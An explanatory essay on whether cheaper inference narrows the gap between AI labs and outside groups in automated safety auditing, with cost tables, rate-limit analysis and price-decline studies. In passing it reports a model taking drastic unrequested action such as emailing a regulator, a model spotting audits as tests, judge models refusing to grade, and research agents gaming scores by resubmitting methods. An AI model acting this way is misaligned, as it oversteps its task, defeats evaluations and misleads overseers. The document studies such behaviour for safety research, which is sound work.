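# Whether cheaper inference narrows or widens the gap between AI labs and outside groups in automated safety research

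## What automated safety research needs, and who does it

AI safety research studies how AI systems come to behave in harmful or unintended ways, and how to prevent it. Much of the work is repetitive, such as writing test scenarios, running them, reading thousands of conversations, and training slightly different versions of a model to see which behaves better. Researchers now hand many of these steps to AI models, which is called automated safety research. Skilled people are still scarce, but a group that has permission to run the right model, and can pay to run it, can use it for some of the work it once had to hire people to do.

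The labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, run those models on their own hardware at close to cost. Most other researchers use the public versions and pay the published price. Prices have been falling, and people disagree about whether that narrows the gap between the two groups.

### One audit from start to finish

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used the open-source tool Petri to run a now-common kind of audit. Each audit starts with a seed instruction, a short description of the behaviour that one model, the auditor, should look for in the target model being tested. The auditor (here Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6) then invents a situation, writes the user's messages, and makes up the results whenever the target tries to open a file or send an email. The conversation lasts at most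 30 turns. A third model, the judge, then grades the transcript from 1 to 10 on questions such as how concerning the target's behaviour was and whether its output mentioned that it might be in a test. The team ran 149 seeds against each of four targets: Sonnet 4.6 itself, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

All of this is inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Developers measure inference in tokens, units of text often shorter than a word, and charge for both the tokens a model reads and those it writes. Outsiders use a developer's hosted model through a paid interface called an API. They pay the list price, a published rate per million tokens, and at that rate a plain audit in this study cost about a dollar before the judge's share. An open-weight model doesn't require an API, because anyone can download its parameters, run it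 on their own machines and modify it.

Training models to refuse harmful requests also hinders safety work, because an audit often consists of asking for harmful things. When Ahlqvist and colleagues had Anthropic's Opus 5 rate the auditor's conduct in 893 transcripts, it declined to rate 126, mostly about cyberattacks or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol declined nine. Labs can avoid these refusals by using a helpful-only model, a version without the usual training to refuse. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports using an earlier model, Mythos 5, and a helpful-only variant of it as the auditors.

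### The two roles of a model

The auditor and the judge do research on the target. Any model that carries out research steps is a research agent, and a group can replace it with a cheaper model that does the job well enough.

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) varied the auditor, the judge and the target independently in a set of Norwegian safety tests, using open-weight models on local hardware and a GPT-5 model as the reference. Of the failures that the reference model rated serious, the smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, marked 44% as minor or harmless. Judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters missed about 10%, and the reference model missed 4% when it graded a second time. So a downloadable judge of moderate size came close to the expensive one. A more capable auditor did not always help. A weak auditor put too little pressure on the targets,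 but the GPT-5 auditor drove the scores of all the safe targets so low that the differences the test was meant to measure between them disappeared. The validation rests on eight scenarios in one language, so the percentages may not carry over to other audits.

Ahlqvist and colleagues had a different reason to swap models. In their more elaborate audits, a copy of the target criticises each of the auditor's moves and suggests how to make it look more like real use. When GPT-5.5 was the critic, only about 9% of its critiques took the audit's purpose into account, against 49% for Opus 4.8, and its audits drifted off their subject. In a small trial, the team kept GPT-5.5 as the target but used Opus 4.8 as the critic, and the audits stayed on their subject.

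A researcher who wants to know how one particular model behaves cannot make that swap. In the same study, greater realism made the audits of every target slower and less blatant, but the targets responded differently. Sonnet 4.6 went along more often with harm embedded in routine work. GPT-5.5 scored as less concerning, largely because its worst behaviour had been drastic action that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic scenarios no longer triggered it. An audit of GPT-5.5, whatever its price, would therefore have taught a researcher little about Sonnet 4.6.

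A commenter on Cleo Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* (2026) makes the same distinction between using AI to speed up research and studying AI. The commenter says studying AI depends much more on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), access to the model's internal workings, and the ability to write the opening of the model's replies.

### What the work consumes

The simplest kind of automated work is the model-written evaluation. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues tested language models with questions that language models had written. Research agents have since moved on to holding whole conversations with a target model and, more recently, to running their own experiments. Writing and checking test items is still cheap because it needs only tokens and some human review. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent that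 looks for faults in existing benchmarks and costs $200 to $400 to run on a benchmark of 500 tasks.

Auditing agents use more tokens because they call several models over many turns, and they need access to the target. They also need considerable human judgement. Ahlqvist and colleagues discarded 32 of 181 ready-made seeds as unsuitable and labelled 65 transcripts by hand to find out which judge to trust. Anthropic's own audit draws on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them written by people.

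Some newer audits also need records of real use. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from the transcript of a coding agent doing a real job and has the auditor continue it towards the behaviour under study. A separate judge checks only the continuation, and only for that behaviour. A lab has such transcripts from its own staff, while Ahlqvist and colleagues relied on four research fellows, who donated about 3,000 real sessions for comparison.

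When agents run whole experiments, the cost of training adds to the cost of inference. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work on the standard problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. Methods are scored from 0 to 1 by the share of the performance lost to weak supervision that they recover. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and API charges.

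In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, out of small open-weight models. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, each of which could use one data-centre GPU for roughly half an hour, for a total of at most about 800 GPU-hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in API charges, while the study's human researchers earned $150 an hour. The best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison favoured the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing a score and the humans could not.

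In both experiments, people still decided what to measure. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing evaluations that agents cannot cheat. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of their 1,601 runs, mostly agents resubmitting the same method, hoping to score higher by chance.

Both teams also show that researchers have more choice of which model to use when they are studying a training method rather than a particular model. Nearly all of the experiments used small open-weight models. The results may not carry over to larger models, however. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Chen and colleagues had more success with a large model, bringing an early version of Opus 4.8 close to the alignment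 scores of the released version. The early version was never public, so only Anthropic and those it gave access to could have run the experiment.

The essay *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* separates "pipeline automation", where models carry out a process people designed, from "research automation", where they also supply the ideas. It argues that models could already take over many safety pipelines, but expresses much more doubt about research automation. The two experiments have made some of that doubt outdated, at least for problems where success can be measured with a score.

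### Who does the work

Labs do the largest-scale automated safety research anyone has described. Anthropic runs about 4,100 audit sessions for each model it compares. Some sessions use copies of its internal code, and a single session can include dozens of conversations.

Outside the labs, governments have set up their own testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which uses Petri to examine whether models would sabotage AI research. The nonprofits METR and Apollo Research evaluate models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Another nonprofit, Meridian Labs, took over Petri's development when Anthropic gave the tool away. Universities and public research institutes also take part. Gautam and colleagues, for example, work mostly at Norwegian ones and ran their tests partly on national computing facilities. Independent researchers and fellows of short training programmes do this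 work too, often with a small grant and an ordinary API account.

These "outside" groups differ greatly in their ties to the labs. *Let's have more partial insiders* counts METR and the UK institute as partial insiders, and lists ways in which positions differ, including influence over decisions, non-disclosure agreements and shares in the company. According to comments on Nardo's essay, OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for an evaluation before release, while Apollo had to use Anthropic's Fable with its restrictions on AI research in place. Anthropic offered the less restricted configuration of that model, Mythos 5, to a small number of trusted partners.

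Even the favoured outside groups may have only part of a lab's access to models. Nardo notes that METR and the UK institute can study models before release but, to Nardo's knowledge, cannot use the best internal models to speed up their own research.

Strictly defined, an outside group is a research team that does not belong to the developer of the model it uses or studies, though many such teams still depend on a developer's goodwill. The audit study is hard to classify. Its lead researchers came from two outside programmes and others came from the UK institute and Meridian Labs, but one of its two senior researchers works for Anthropic, and Anthropic provided most of the computing power.

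### What would count as closing the gap

The gap between labs and outside groups can mean a difference in the tokens each can afford, the questions each can answer, or the findings each produces. Cheaper inference won't necessarily affect all three in the same way.

In a hypothetical case, an outside group has $10,000 to spend on audits, a lab has $1 million, and a reliable comparison of two models takes 5,000 audits. At $10 per audit, the group can run 1,000 audits and the lab 100,000, so only the lab can make the comparison. If the price drops to $1, the group can run 10,000 audits, which is enough for the comparison, even though the lab can also run ten times as many as before and the group's share of the tokens has not changed.

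The gap can also widen, because newer models raise the number of tokens needed for a convincing answer. Ahlqvist and colleagues asked each target model to pick the more realistic of two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use. Opus 4.8 picked the plain audit only 2% of the time, which suggests that it could usually tell a test from real work. To make the audits more realistic, the team had the auditor draft four versions of every move, revise each twice with criticism from a copy of the target, and choose among the results in a knockout contest. Each move then took 12 calls to the auditor, 8 to the critic, 11 comparisons and one call to the target, compared with two calls in total for a plain audit. This raised the cost of each Opus 4.8 audit 23-fold, and the model still picked the audit only 7% of the time. A group that can easily afford the plain audit may therefore be further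 than before from an answer it can trust. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly argues that any given ability soon becomes cheap to run, while a thorough evaluation of the newest abilities may cost millions of dollars a year.

Besides tokens and access, a group needs experienced people to design the tests and interpret the results. Without them, it will mostly produce more transcripts rather than findings. Outside groups can offer independence, which a lab cannot provide for itself. Gautam and colleagues argue that a safety comparison is more credible when the tool used does not come from the vendor of a model under test, and Anthropic gave the same reason for handing Petri over.

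People who expect cheap inference to narrow the gap argue that there is more work than the labs can do alone. When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it argued that no single organisation could audit all the ways in which AI systems might fail, and that many groups should share the task. Its demonstration covered 14 models and 111 seeds and ran entirely over a public API, so an outsider with a modest budget could have done the same. The low hourly cost of Chen and colleagues' agents also supports this view, since a small group benefits greatly when it can get for a few dollars work that it could not afford at $150. The argument is strongest for work on models that anyone can already use.

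Nardo, writing in July 2026, takes the opposing view that the labs' advantage is likely to grow. Nardo expects public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and argues that this delay will matter more as progress speeds up. Having the newer model might now make research twice as fast, and later sixty times as fast. The sixtyfold figure is a guess based on a forecast of very fast progress, but Nardo's ranking of the causes of the labs' advantage doesn't depend on it. Nardo ranks models that labs never release first, followed by late release, safeguards, cost and rate limits, and lack of fine-tuning. Several commenters would rank safeguards higher because refusals were already blocking their work. Nardo expects frontier prices to rise but is fairly relaxed about cost, believing that philanthropists could cover it if labs sold their best models to outside researchers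 without a markup.

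## What the same audit costs inside a lab and outside it

Suppose a group runs 1,000 audit scenarios against one model, and the models involved read 200 million input tokens and write 20 million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those rates, the input costs $1,000 and the output costs $500, so the audit costs $1,500, or $1.50 per scenario. This is close to the cost of Ahlqvist and colleagues' plain audits.

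A lab and an outside group use the same number of tokens to run the same audit. The lab avoids paying the list price, but its savings depend on how much of that price is profit and on what else it could have done with the machines. Outside groups also face limits on how fast they can spend, which can delay a new group's audit by months.

### Counting the tokens

Most of the 200 million input tokens are repeats, because a model rereads the whole conversation each time it writes a message, and the developer charges for all of it. In a ten-turn scenario where the auditor and the target each write 800 tokens per turn, the auditor starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and the target with 800. On its tenth call, the auditor reads its instructions and the nine finished turns, 16,400 tokens in all, to write 800 more. After the last turn, the judge reads the 16,000-token transcript and 4,000 tokens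 of grading instructions, and writes a 4,000-token assessment.

| Role | Calls per scenario | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 10 | 92,000 | 8,000 |
| Target | 10 | 88,000 | 8,000 |
| Judge | 1 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | 21 | 200,000 | 20,000 |

Longer conversations cost disproportionately more because of the rereading. Going from ten turns to 20 raises output from 20,000 tokens to 36,000, but input from 200,000 to 716,000. Anyone budgeting an audit should therefore choose the number of turns before the number of scenarios.

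Several other things can raise the token count. Tools add tokens to every call. In Anthropic's system, the standard set for operating a computer adds about 4,500. Giving those tools to the target alone would add 45,000 input tokens per scenario in the example, an increase of more than a fifth. Documents can add even more, since a long research paper is about 125,000 tokens and the model rereads it on every later turn. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers charge for it as output, so a target that reasons at length could use several times the 800 tokens assumed here.

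According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, the documentation for the company's cheapest current model, the newer Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than Haiku 4.5 did, so prices per token are not quite comparable between models. The simplest remedy is to run about 20 scenarios first and check the token counts the API returns with each reply.

### Turning tokens into a budget

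Anthropic's most capable generally available model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The example audit costs $2,400 if that model plays all three roles. It costs $30 with Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic prices at $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI's prices had a similar spread in late September 2026. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50, or $3,000 for the audit, and GPT-6 Luna cost the same as Haiku.

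The cheapest rates apply only to short prompts. Haiku costs five times as much when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the model's input price doubles and its output price rises by half when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. The longest prompt in the example is 20,000 tokens, so neither surcharge applies, but an audit that starts from a long coding session could easily trigger one.

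Few groups need to pay the full list price. The largest saving here comes from caching, where the developer stores text a model has already processed and charges much less when the model rereads it. Anthropic charges 25% more than the normal input price to store text for five minutes. Rereading it then costs $0.20 per million tokens on Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the normal rate. In the example, about 148 million input tokens are repeats, 32 million are new text worth storing, and the judge reads the remaining 20 million only once. Caching cuts the input bill from $1,600 to about $510. Output still costs $800, so the total is about $1,310.

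Anthropic and OpenAI also charge half price for batches, which are large sets of requests that they process when they have capacity. A team can send all 1,000 transcripts to the judge in one batch, which saves another $160. Batches are poorly suited to live conversations, because each message depends on the last. The team could send the first message of all 1,000 conversations as one batch, then the replies as another, but it would need 20 batches in a row, and the stored text might expire between them.

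The budget also has to cover failed and repeated runs. Tools crash, conversations drift off the subject, and judges sometimes refuse to grade. On Fable 5.2, Anthropic blocks many queries about biology and cybersecurity or has an Opus model answer them, and a transcript with an Opus answer in it no longer shows only Fable's behavior. Models also behave differently from one run to the next, so running each scenario only once can mislead. If the group runs every scenario three times and redoes a tenth of the runs, the bill is 3.3 times what it would be for running each scenario once with no failures.

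| Running total | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $2,400 | $30 |
| With caching | $1,310 | $17 |
| With the judge's work in a batch | $1,150 | $15 |
| Three runs of each scenario, a tenth redone | $3,800 | $51 |

A group studying Fable 5.2 has to pay Fable's price only for the target. With Haiku as the auditor and judge, a single pass costs about $510 instead of $1,150. The saving is worthwhile only if the cheaper model does those jobs well enough, and the weakest models in Gautam and colleagues' tests did not.

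Staff time can easily cost more than the tokens. Chen and colleagues' human researchers earned $150 an hour. At that rate, reading 100 transcripts for six minutes each costs $1,500. A lab also pays for this time, probably at a higher hourly rate, so its cheaper tokens lower only part of its bill.

### What the tokens cost a lab

For a lab, the relevant figure is the marginal cost, or what it spends to produce one more token. Chips are usually the largest part, and the lab either rents them or buys them and writes them off over several years. Running them also takes electricity, cooling, buildings and network equipment.

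The cost of a token also depends on utilisation, the share of a machine's capacity that is in use. If a machine costs $20 an hour and can produce 10 million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost $2 when it is always busy. At 60% utilisation it produces only 6 million tokens an hour, so a million cost $3.33. In a rough calculation of Anthropic's profits, the investment analysts at 22V Research (2026) assume that the company runs at 60% utilisation and sells only half of its capacity to customers.

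Company accounts give a first idea of the margin. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure and had revenue of $16.956 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the filing for Anthropic's planned share sale. These costs were 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. Over the first half of the year they were 55%, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra points out that the costs go beyond serving customers. They also include training and research, so the average cost of serving customers was probably well below 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

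The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave a more direct figure in March 2025, when it published one day's serving costs for its V3 and R1 models. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the machines cost about $87,000. The tokens would have brought in about $562,000 at R1's list price, so the cost was about 15% of list price. DeepSeek's real income was much lower because it charged less for V3, gave discounts at night and let people use its app for free. The 15% figure is therefore a poor guide to DeepSeek's profits, but an outside group needs to compare cost with list price, and the figure does that. However, the models were unusually cheap to run and are now old.

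If the true share is between 15% and 58%, the $3,800 Fable audit would cost Anthropic between about $600 and $2,200. An outside group would pay from just under twice to more than six times as much for the same work. That is a handicap, but a much smaller one than the 80-fold difference between Fable's price and Haiku's. For many audits, the choice of model will affect the bill more than whether a lab or an outside group runs the audit.

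The range is wide because it is hard to infer much about any one token from company totals. Investors usually look at gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Before the filing was public, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. According to the filing, 52% of that quarter's revenue was left after all spending on computing, including training, so the estimate looks low unless Anthropic has other large direct costs.

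The revenue figure also has problems. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic counts sales through cloud marketplaces "gross". This means the figure includes any part of the customer's payment that the cloud company keeps. About a fifth of Anthropic's revenue comes from subscriptions, which have no fixed price per token. And a single margin for the whole company can't show whether Fable and Haiku have the same mark-up.

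The next token can also cost a lab far more than the average token when the lab has to rent extra machines to meet demand. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had rented $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, which cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. The $5.0 billion was about half of the quarter's spending on computing and infrastructure.

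### Whether a lab's tokens are nearly free

If a lab has already paid for its machines and some are idle, perhaps at night, an audit on them costs little more than the electricity. Safety teams can use these idle machines because most audits can wait a few hours.

When the lab's machines are full, it has to give something up to run the audit, and the value of what it gives up is the audit's opportunity cost. If the audit displaces paying customers, that cost is what they would have paid, so the lab's safety team in effect pays about the same price as everyone else. If the audit displaces a training run, the cost is probably at least as high, because the lab must value the training more than the revenue if it chose not to sell the capacity.

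Anthropic seems to have been in that position for much of 2026. It rented $5 billion of expensive machines, which a company with plenty of idle ones wouldn't have done, although Anthropic might still have had spare capacity at quiet hours. The situation could reverse, because the company has signed contracts for about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Sacra warns that weak demand could leave Anthropic with payments that customers' usage doesn't cover. Its researchers would then have many idle machines, and their tokens would be close to free.

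The claim is more convincing as a description of budgets. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent an average of about $1,240 a second on computing and infrastructure. At list price the whole audit costs $3,800, which is about three seconds of that spending but more than a third of the budget of an outside group with $10,000. A lab can repeat an audit because a result looks odd, or try an idea that will probably fail, without raising money first. Its budget is large enough to allow this even if it paid list price for every token.

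Safety teams inside a lab still have to compete with other teams for computing power. Labs publish little about how they divide it, and the best-known commitment dates from July 2023, when OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, and OpenAI pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The pledge didn't cover computing power OpenAI bought later, so it would have become a smaller share of the total as the company grew.

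In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more. An outside researcher with a grant and an API account can at least calculate how many tokens the grant will buy.

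### Rate limits and calendar time

Besides the cost, an outside group faces limits that developers set on how fast customers can use their models. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes two main kinds, a cap on spending per calendar month and separate caps on input and output tokens per minute. Both kinds depend on the customer's tier, which Anthropic assigns mainly by past use.

The limit per minute determines how many agents can work at once. If each conversation in the example takes ten minutes, including the judge's assessment, it produces about 2,000 output tokens a minute. Anthropic's lowest standard tier, Start, allows a customer 100,000 output tokens a minute with Fable 5.2, enough for 50 conversations at once. The 1,000 scenarios then take 20 rounds of ten minutes, or three hours and 20 minutes. The highest standard tier, Scale, allows 400 conversations at once and would finish the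 work in about 25 minutes. Input is less of a problem because text the model rereads from the cache doesn't count towards the limit.

The monthly caps cause much longer delays. When a customer reaches the cap, Anthropic stops answering its requests until the first of the next month, unless the customer gets a higher limit. The table shows what happens to a group that starts the Fable audit at the beginning of a month and stays on the same tier.

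| Tier | Monthly cap | Time at the output limit, one pass | One pass ($1,150) ends in | Full audit ($3,800) ends in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 3 hours 20 minutes | Month 3 | Month 8 |
| Build | $1,000 | 67 minutes | Month 2 | Month 4 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 25 minutes | Month 1 | Month 1 |

A group on the Start tier could therefore have the money for the audit and still need more than seven months to run it. With Haiku in all three roles, the full audit costs $51 and fits within a single month on any of these tiers. The delays are worst for expensive audits of the newest models. If Ahlqvist and colleagues' more realistic method raised the cost 23-fold here too, a single pass would cost about $26,000. A Start customer would need more than four years to spend that much under the cap, while a Scale customer could finish in about ten hours.

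In practice, few groups would wait that long. Customers move up the tiers as they use the API more, and they can ask for a higher limit. But they can't pay to move up, and Anthropic accepts requests only from customers who already use at least half of their current limits. New customers may start on an evaluation tier with lower limits than the Start tier. Anthropic also restricts how quickly usage can grow from one minute to the next, so a group that suddenly launches hundreds of agents may get errors while still below its normal limit. Anthropic's fast mode speeds up a model by up to 2.5 times for twice the price, but it also uses up the monthly cap twice as fast.

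The limits matter much less once a group reaches the Scale tier. According to Sacra, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 950 of its own agents had used 210 million tokens in 21 hours while searching biological data. That is nearly the same number of tokens as in the example audit, and the limits on Fable 5.2 would let a Scale customer use that many in less than five hours. Customers with very large projects need to negotiate their limits with the company, and they may also be able to negotiate a research discount.

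An outside group can avoid most of the delay by planning for it. It can open its account and start small pilot runs months before the main audit, so it has a record of use when it asks for a higher limit. It can also use one company's model as the target and another's as the auditor and judge, since each developer counts only use of its own models toward its limit.

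## How to tell whether a price fall narrows the gap

When tokens get cheaper, a lab and an outside group can both use more of them. The gap narrows only if the extra tokens improve the group's findings more than the lab's. The group also has to be paying one of the prices that fell, and some prices have hardly moved.

### Which price has fallen

The fastest published price falls are for the cheapest way to reach a fixed level of ability. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured this for the research group Epoch AI on five benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers) in maths, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that in January 2025 a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75%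 on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

The rate varies between tasks. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on maths. They fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold two years later. An earlier study, published by Epoch AI in 2025, found rates between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls in that study were the most recent, so it was unclear whether they would last.

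In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated a lower range of 5- to 10-fold a year, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it used to finish a test, so a model that reasons at length counts as expensive even if each token is cheap. On the science exam, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A group that already uses a small, cheap judge should therefore expect its bill to fall slowly. Software engineering resembles an audit of a coding agent more than an exam does, but their data on it are too sparse to show that prices fell at all.

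Studies of list prices show much slower falls. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with an estimate of each model's capability to track the price per token at a given capability. That price fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%), and all of the fall came in 2025. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which means yearly falls of about 47% and 36%.

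Part of the disagreement comes from which models each study counts. Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues follow the cheapest models that can do the job, as a careful buyer would, while Zhu averages over all models on sale. But even when Zhu tracked the cheapest listing among models above the January 2025 median in capability, the price fell only about 37% a year. Zhu's figures are per token, and Zhu could not establish from the data whether the cost of a finished task fell. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to refute the 13-fold estimate. A group planning a budget should try both a fast and a slow rate of price decline.

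The target of an audit is a specific model, and according to Zhu, models that stayed on sale fell in price by only about 7% a year. Buyers get more for their money mainly because new models arrive at close to the price of the models they surpass. A researcher who wants to study Claude Fable 5.2 a year from now will therefore probably pay about today's rate. In the audit priced earlier, a single pass with Fable as the target and Haiku in the other two roles cost about $510, nearly all of it for the target. Another 13-fold fall in the price of auditors and judges would save less than $15.

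| What the group pays for | Yearly change in price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | Falls 13-fold | Roodman and Bye |
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score, different tests and dates | Falls 5- to 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
| A token at a given capability, averaged over the market | Falls about 40% | Zhu |
| A token from one named model | Falls about 7% | Zhu |
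| Running the best model of the day on a benchmark | Rises 3- to 18-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |

Rates of price decline at a fixed benchmark score may also overstate the savings for safety work. Benchmarks have known answers, some of which end up in training data. Zhu could test nine benchmarks for this, and six showed patterns consistent with such leaks. A cheap new model can match an older one on a benchmark and still be a worse judge of a transcript. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article adds that open-ended work also requires retries, checking and human approval, and expects the price of all that to fall much more slowly. Before relying on the savings, a group can check a cheaper judge against hand-labelled transcripts, as Ahlqvist and colleagues did.

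### What newer models do to the bill

The last row of the table is consistent with the first. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which token prices fall 10-fold but a slightly better result needs 100 times as many tokens, so the best available result becomes ten times more expensive. On the science exam, they associate roughly half of the measured progress with higher spending on inference. In their data, the average cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose, and a single run of the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified now costs thousands of dollars on some models. They warn that if this continues, access to the best performance may concentrate among users with large budgets.

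The philosopher Toby Ord looked for the same trend in agents. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, which Ord published in December 2025, used a METR chart of time horizon against spending to work out what each agent cost for work that would take a human an hour. At their most economical, the agents ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. The hourly cost was much higher on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, the same as the human engineers, on two-hour tasks.

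Ord sees moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents is rising exponentially, but there are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. METR estimated the costs of the two most expensive agents from the prices of o1, an older model. Ord also divides a spending limit by the time horizon, and that limit has to be high enough for the longest tasks an agent completes, so the result overstates the cost of a typical task. It is more certain that every agent's time horizon stopped growing at some point, however much more METR spent on it.

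*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and used 2.5 billion tokens, or roughly $1.84 and 115,000 tokens each. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that evaluating one frontier model on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and reasoning, can cost $2,829 before caching. Three such evaluations would use most of a $10,000 budget.

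Better design can offset some of this. The same article describes a $22,000 comparison by Exgentic in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent set-ups. If prices fell 13-fold a year, a group would have to wait about 16 months to save that much. Kapoor and colleagues also found that o4-mini scored 27% on a set of scientific tasks at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%.

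On a fixed budget, a group can afford more studies only if the price per token falls faster than the number of tokens per study rises. Ahlqvist and colleagues' more realistic audits cost 23 times as much as plain ones. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a realistic audit will cost what a plain one did after about 15 months. At 5-fold a year this takes almost two years, and at Zhu's 40% a year it takes about six. The 13-fold rate applies only to models that the group can replace with cheaper ones, which may not include the critic in those audits because it was a copy of the target.

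### Why the token ratio stays the same

Let B be the lab's budget and c its cost per token, and let b be the outside group's budget and p the price it pays. The lab can run B ÷ c tokens and the group can run b ÷ p. The lab therefore has this many times as many tokens as the group:

(B ÷ b) × (p ÷ c)

If the lab has 100 times as much money as an outside group, and the list price p is twice the lab's own cost c, the lab can run 200 times as many tokens. If better chips and more efficient models then cut both c and p 13-fold, each side can run 13 times as many tokens as before, and the ratio is still 200.

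The ratio does change if p and c fall by different factors. When competition forces a lab to accept a smaller profit on each token, p falls but c does not, so outside groups gain. Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing price falls across all models with those for open-weight models, which sell for close to cost because many companies can host them. On a maths competition, prices for a given score fell 11.7-fold a year across all models and 4.7-fold for open-weight models. If shrinking margins explained the whole difference, they would cut a token ratio of 200 to about 80 in one year. On the science exam, the two rates were much closer, at 5.3-fold and 4.6-fold. The uncertainty ranges overlap on both tests, so the differences could be due to chance.

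Competition can't keep lowering the ratio for long. On the earlier estimates of Anthropic's costs, p is about 1.7 to 6.7 times c, so the ratio could fall by at most that factor before the company sold tokens at a loss. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article suspects that investors already cover part of the cost of what customers buy. If so, outside groups are receiving a subsidy, and the ratio would rise again when it ended.

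### From tokens to findings

Suppose a lab can use 100 million tokens and an outside group 1 million. At 220,000 tokens per scenario, as in the example audit, the lab can run about 450 scenarios and the group four or five. After a 13-fold price fall, the lab can use 1.3 billion tokens, enough for about 5,900 scenarios. The group can use 13 million, enough for about 59.

The effect of a price fall on the gap in findings depends on how the value of the work grows with the number of tokens. The table shows four possibilities, where N is the number of tokens in millions. Each row uses different units of value, so only changes within a row are meaningful.

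| Value of the work | Lab's lead before | Lab's lead after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − exp(−N/10), which levels off at 1 | 0.90 | 0.27 | Narrows |
| Logarithm of N | 4.6 | 4.6 | Stays the same |
| Square root of N | 9 | 32 | Widens |
| 1 for a finished study that needs 10 million tokens, 0 for an unfinished one | 1 | 0 | Closes |

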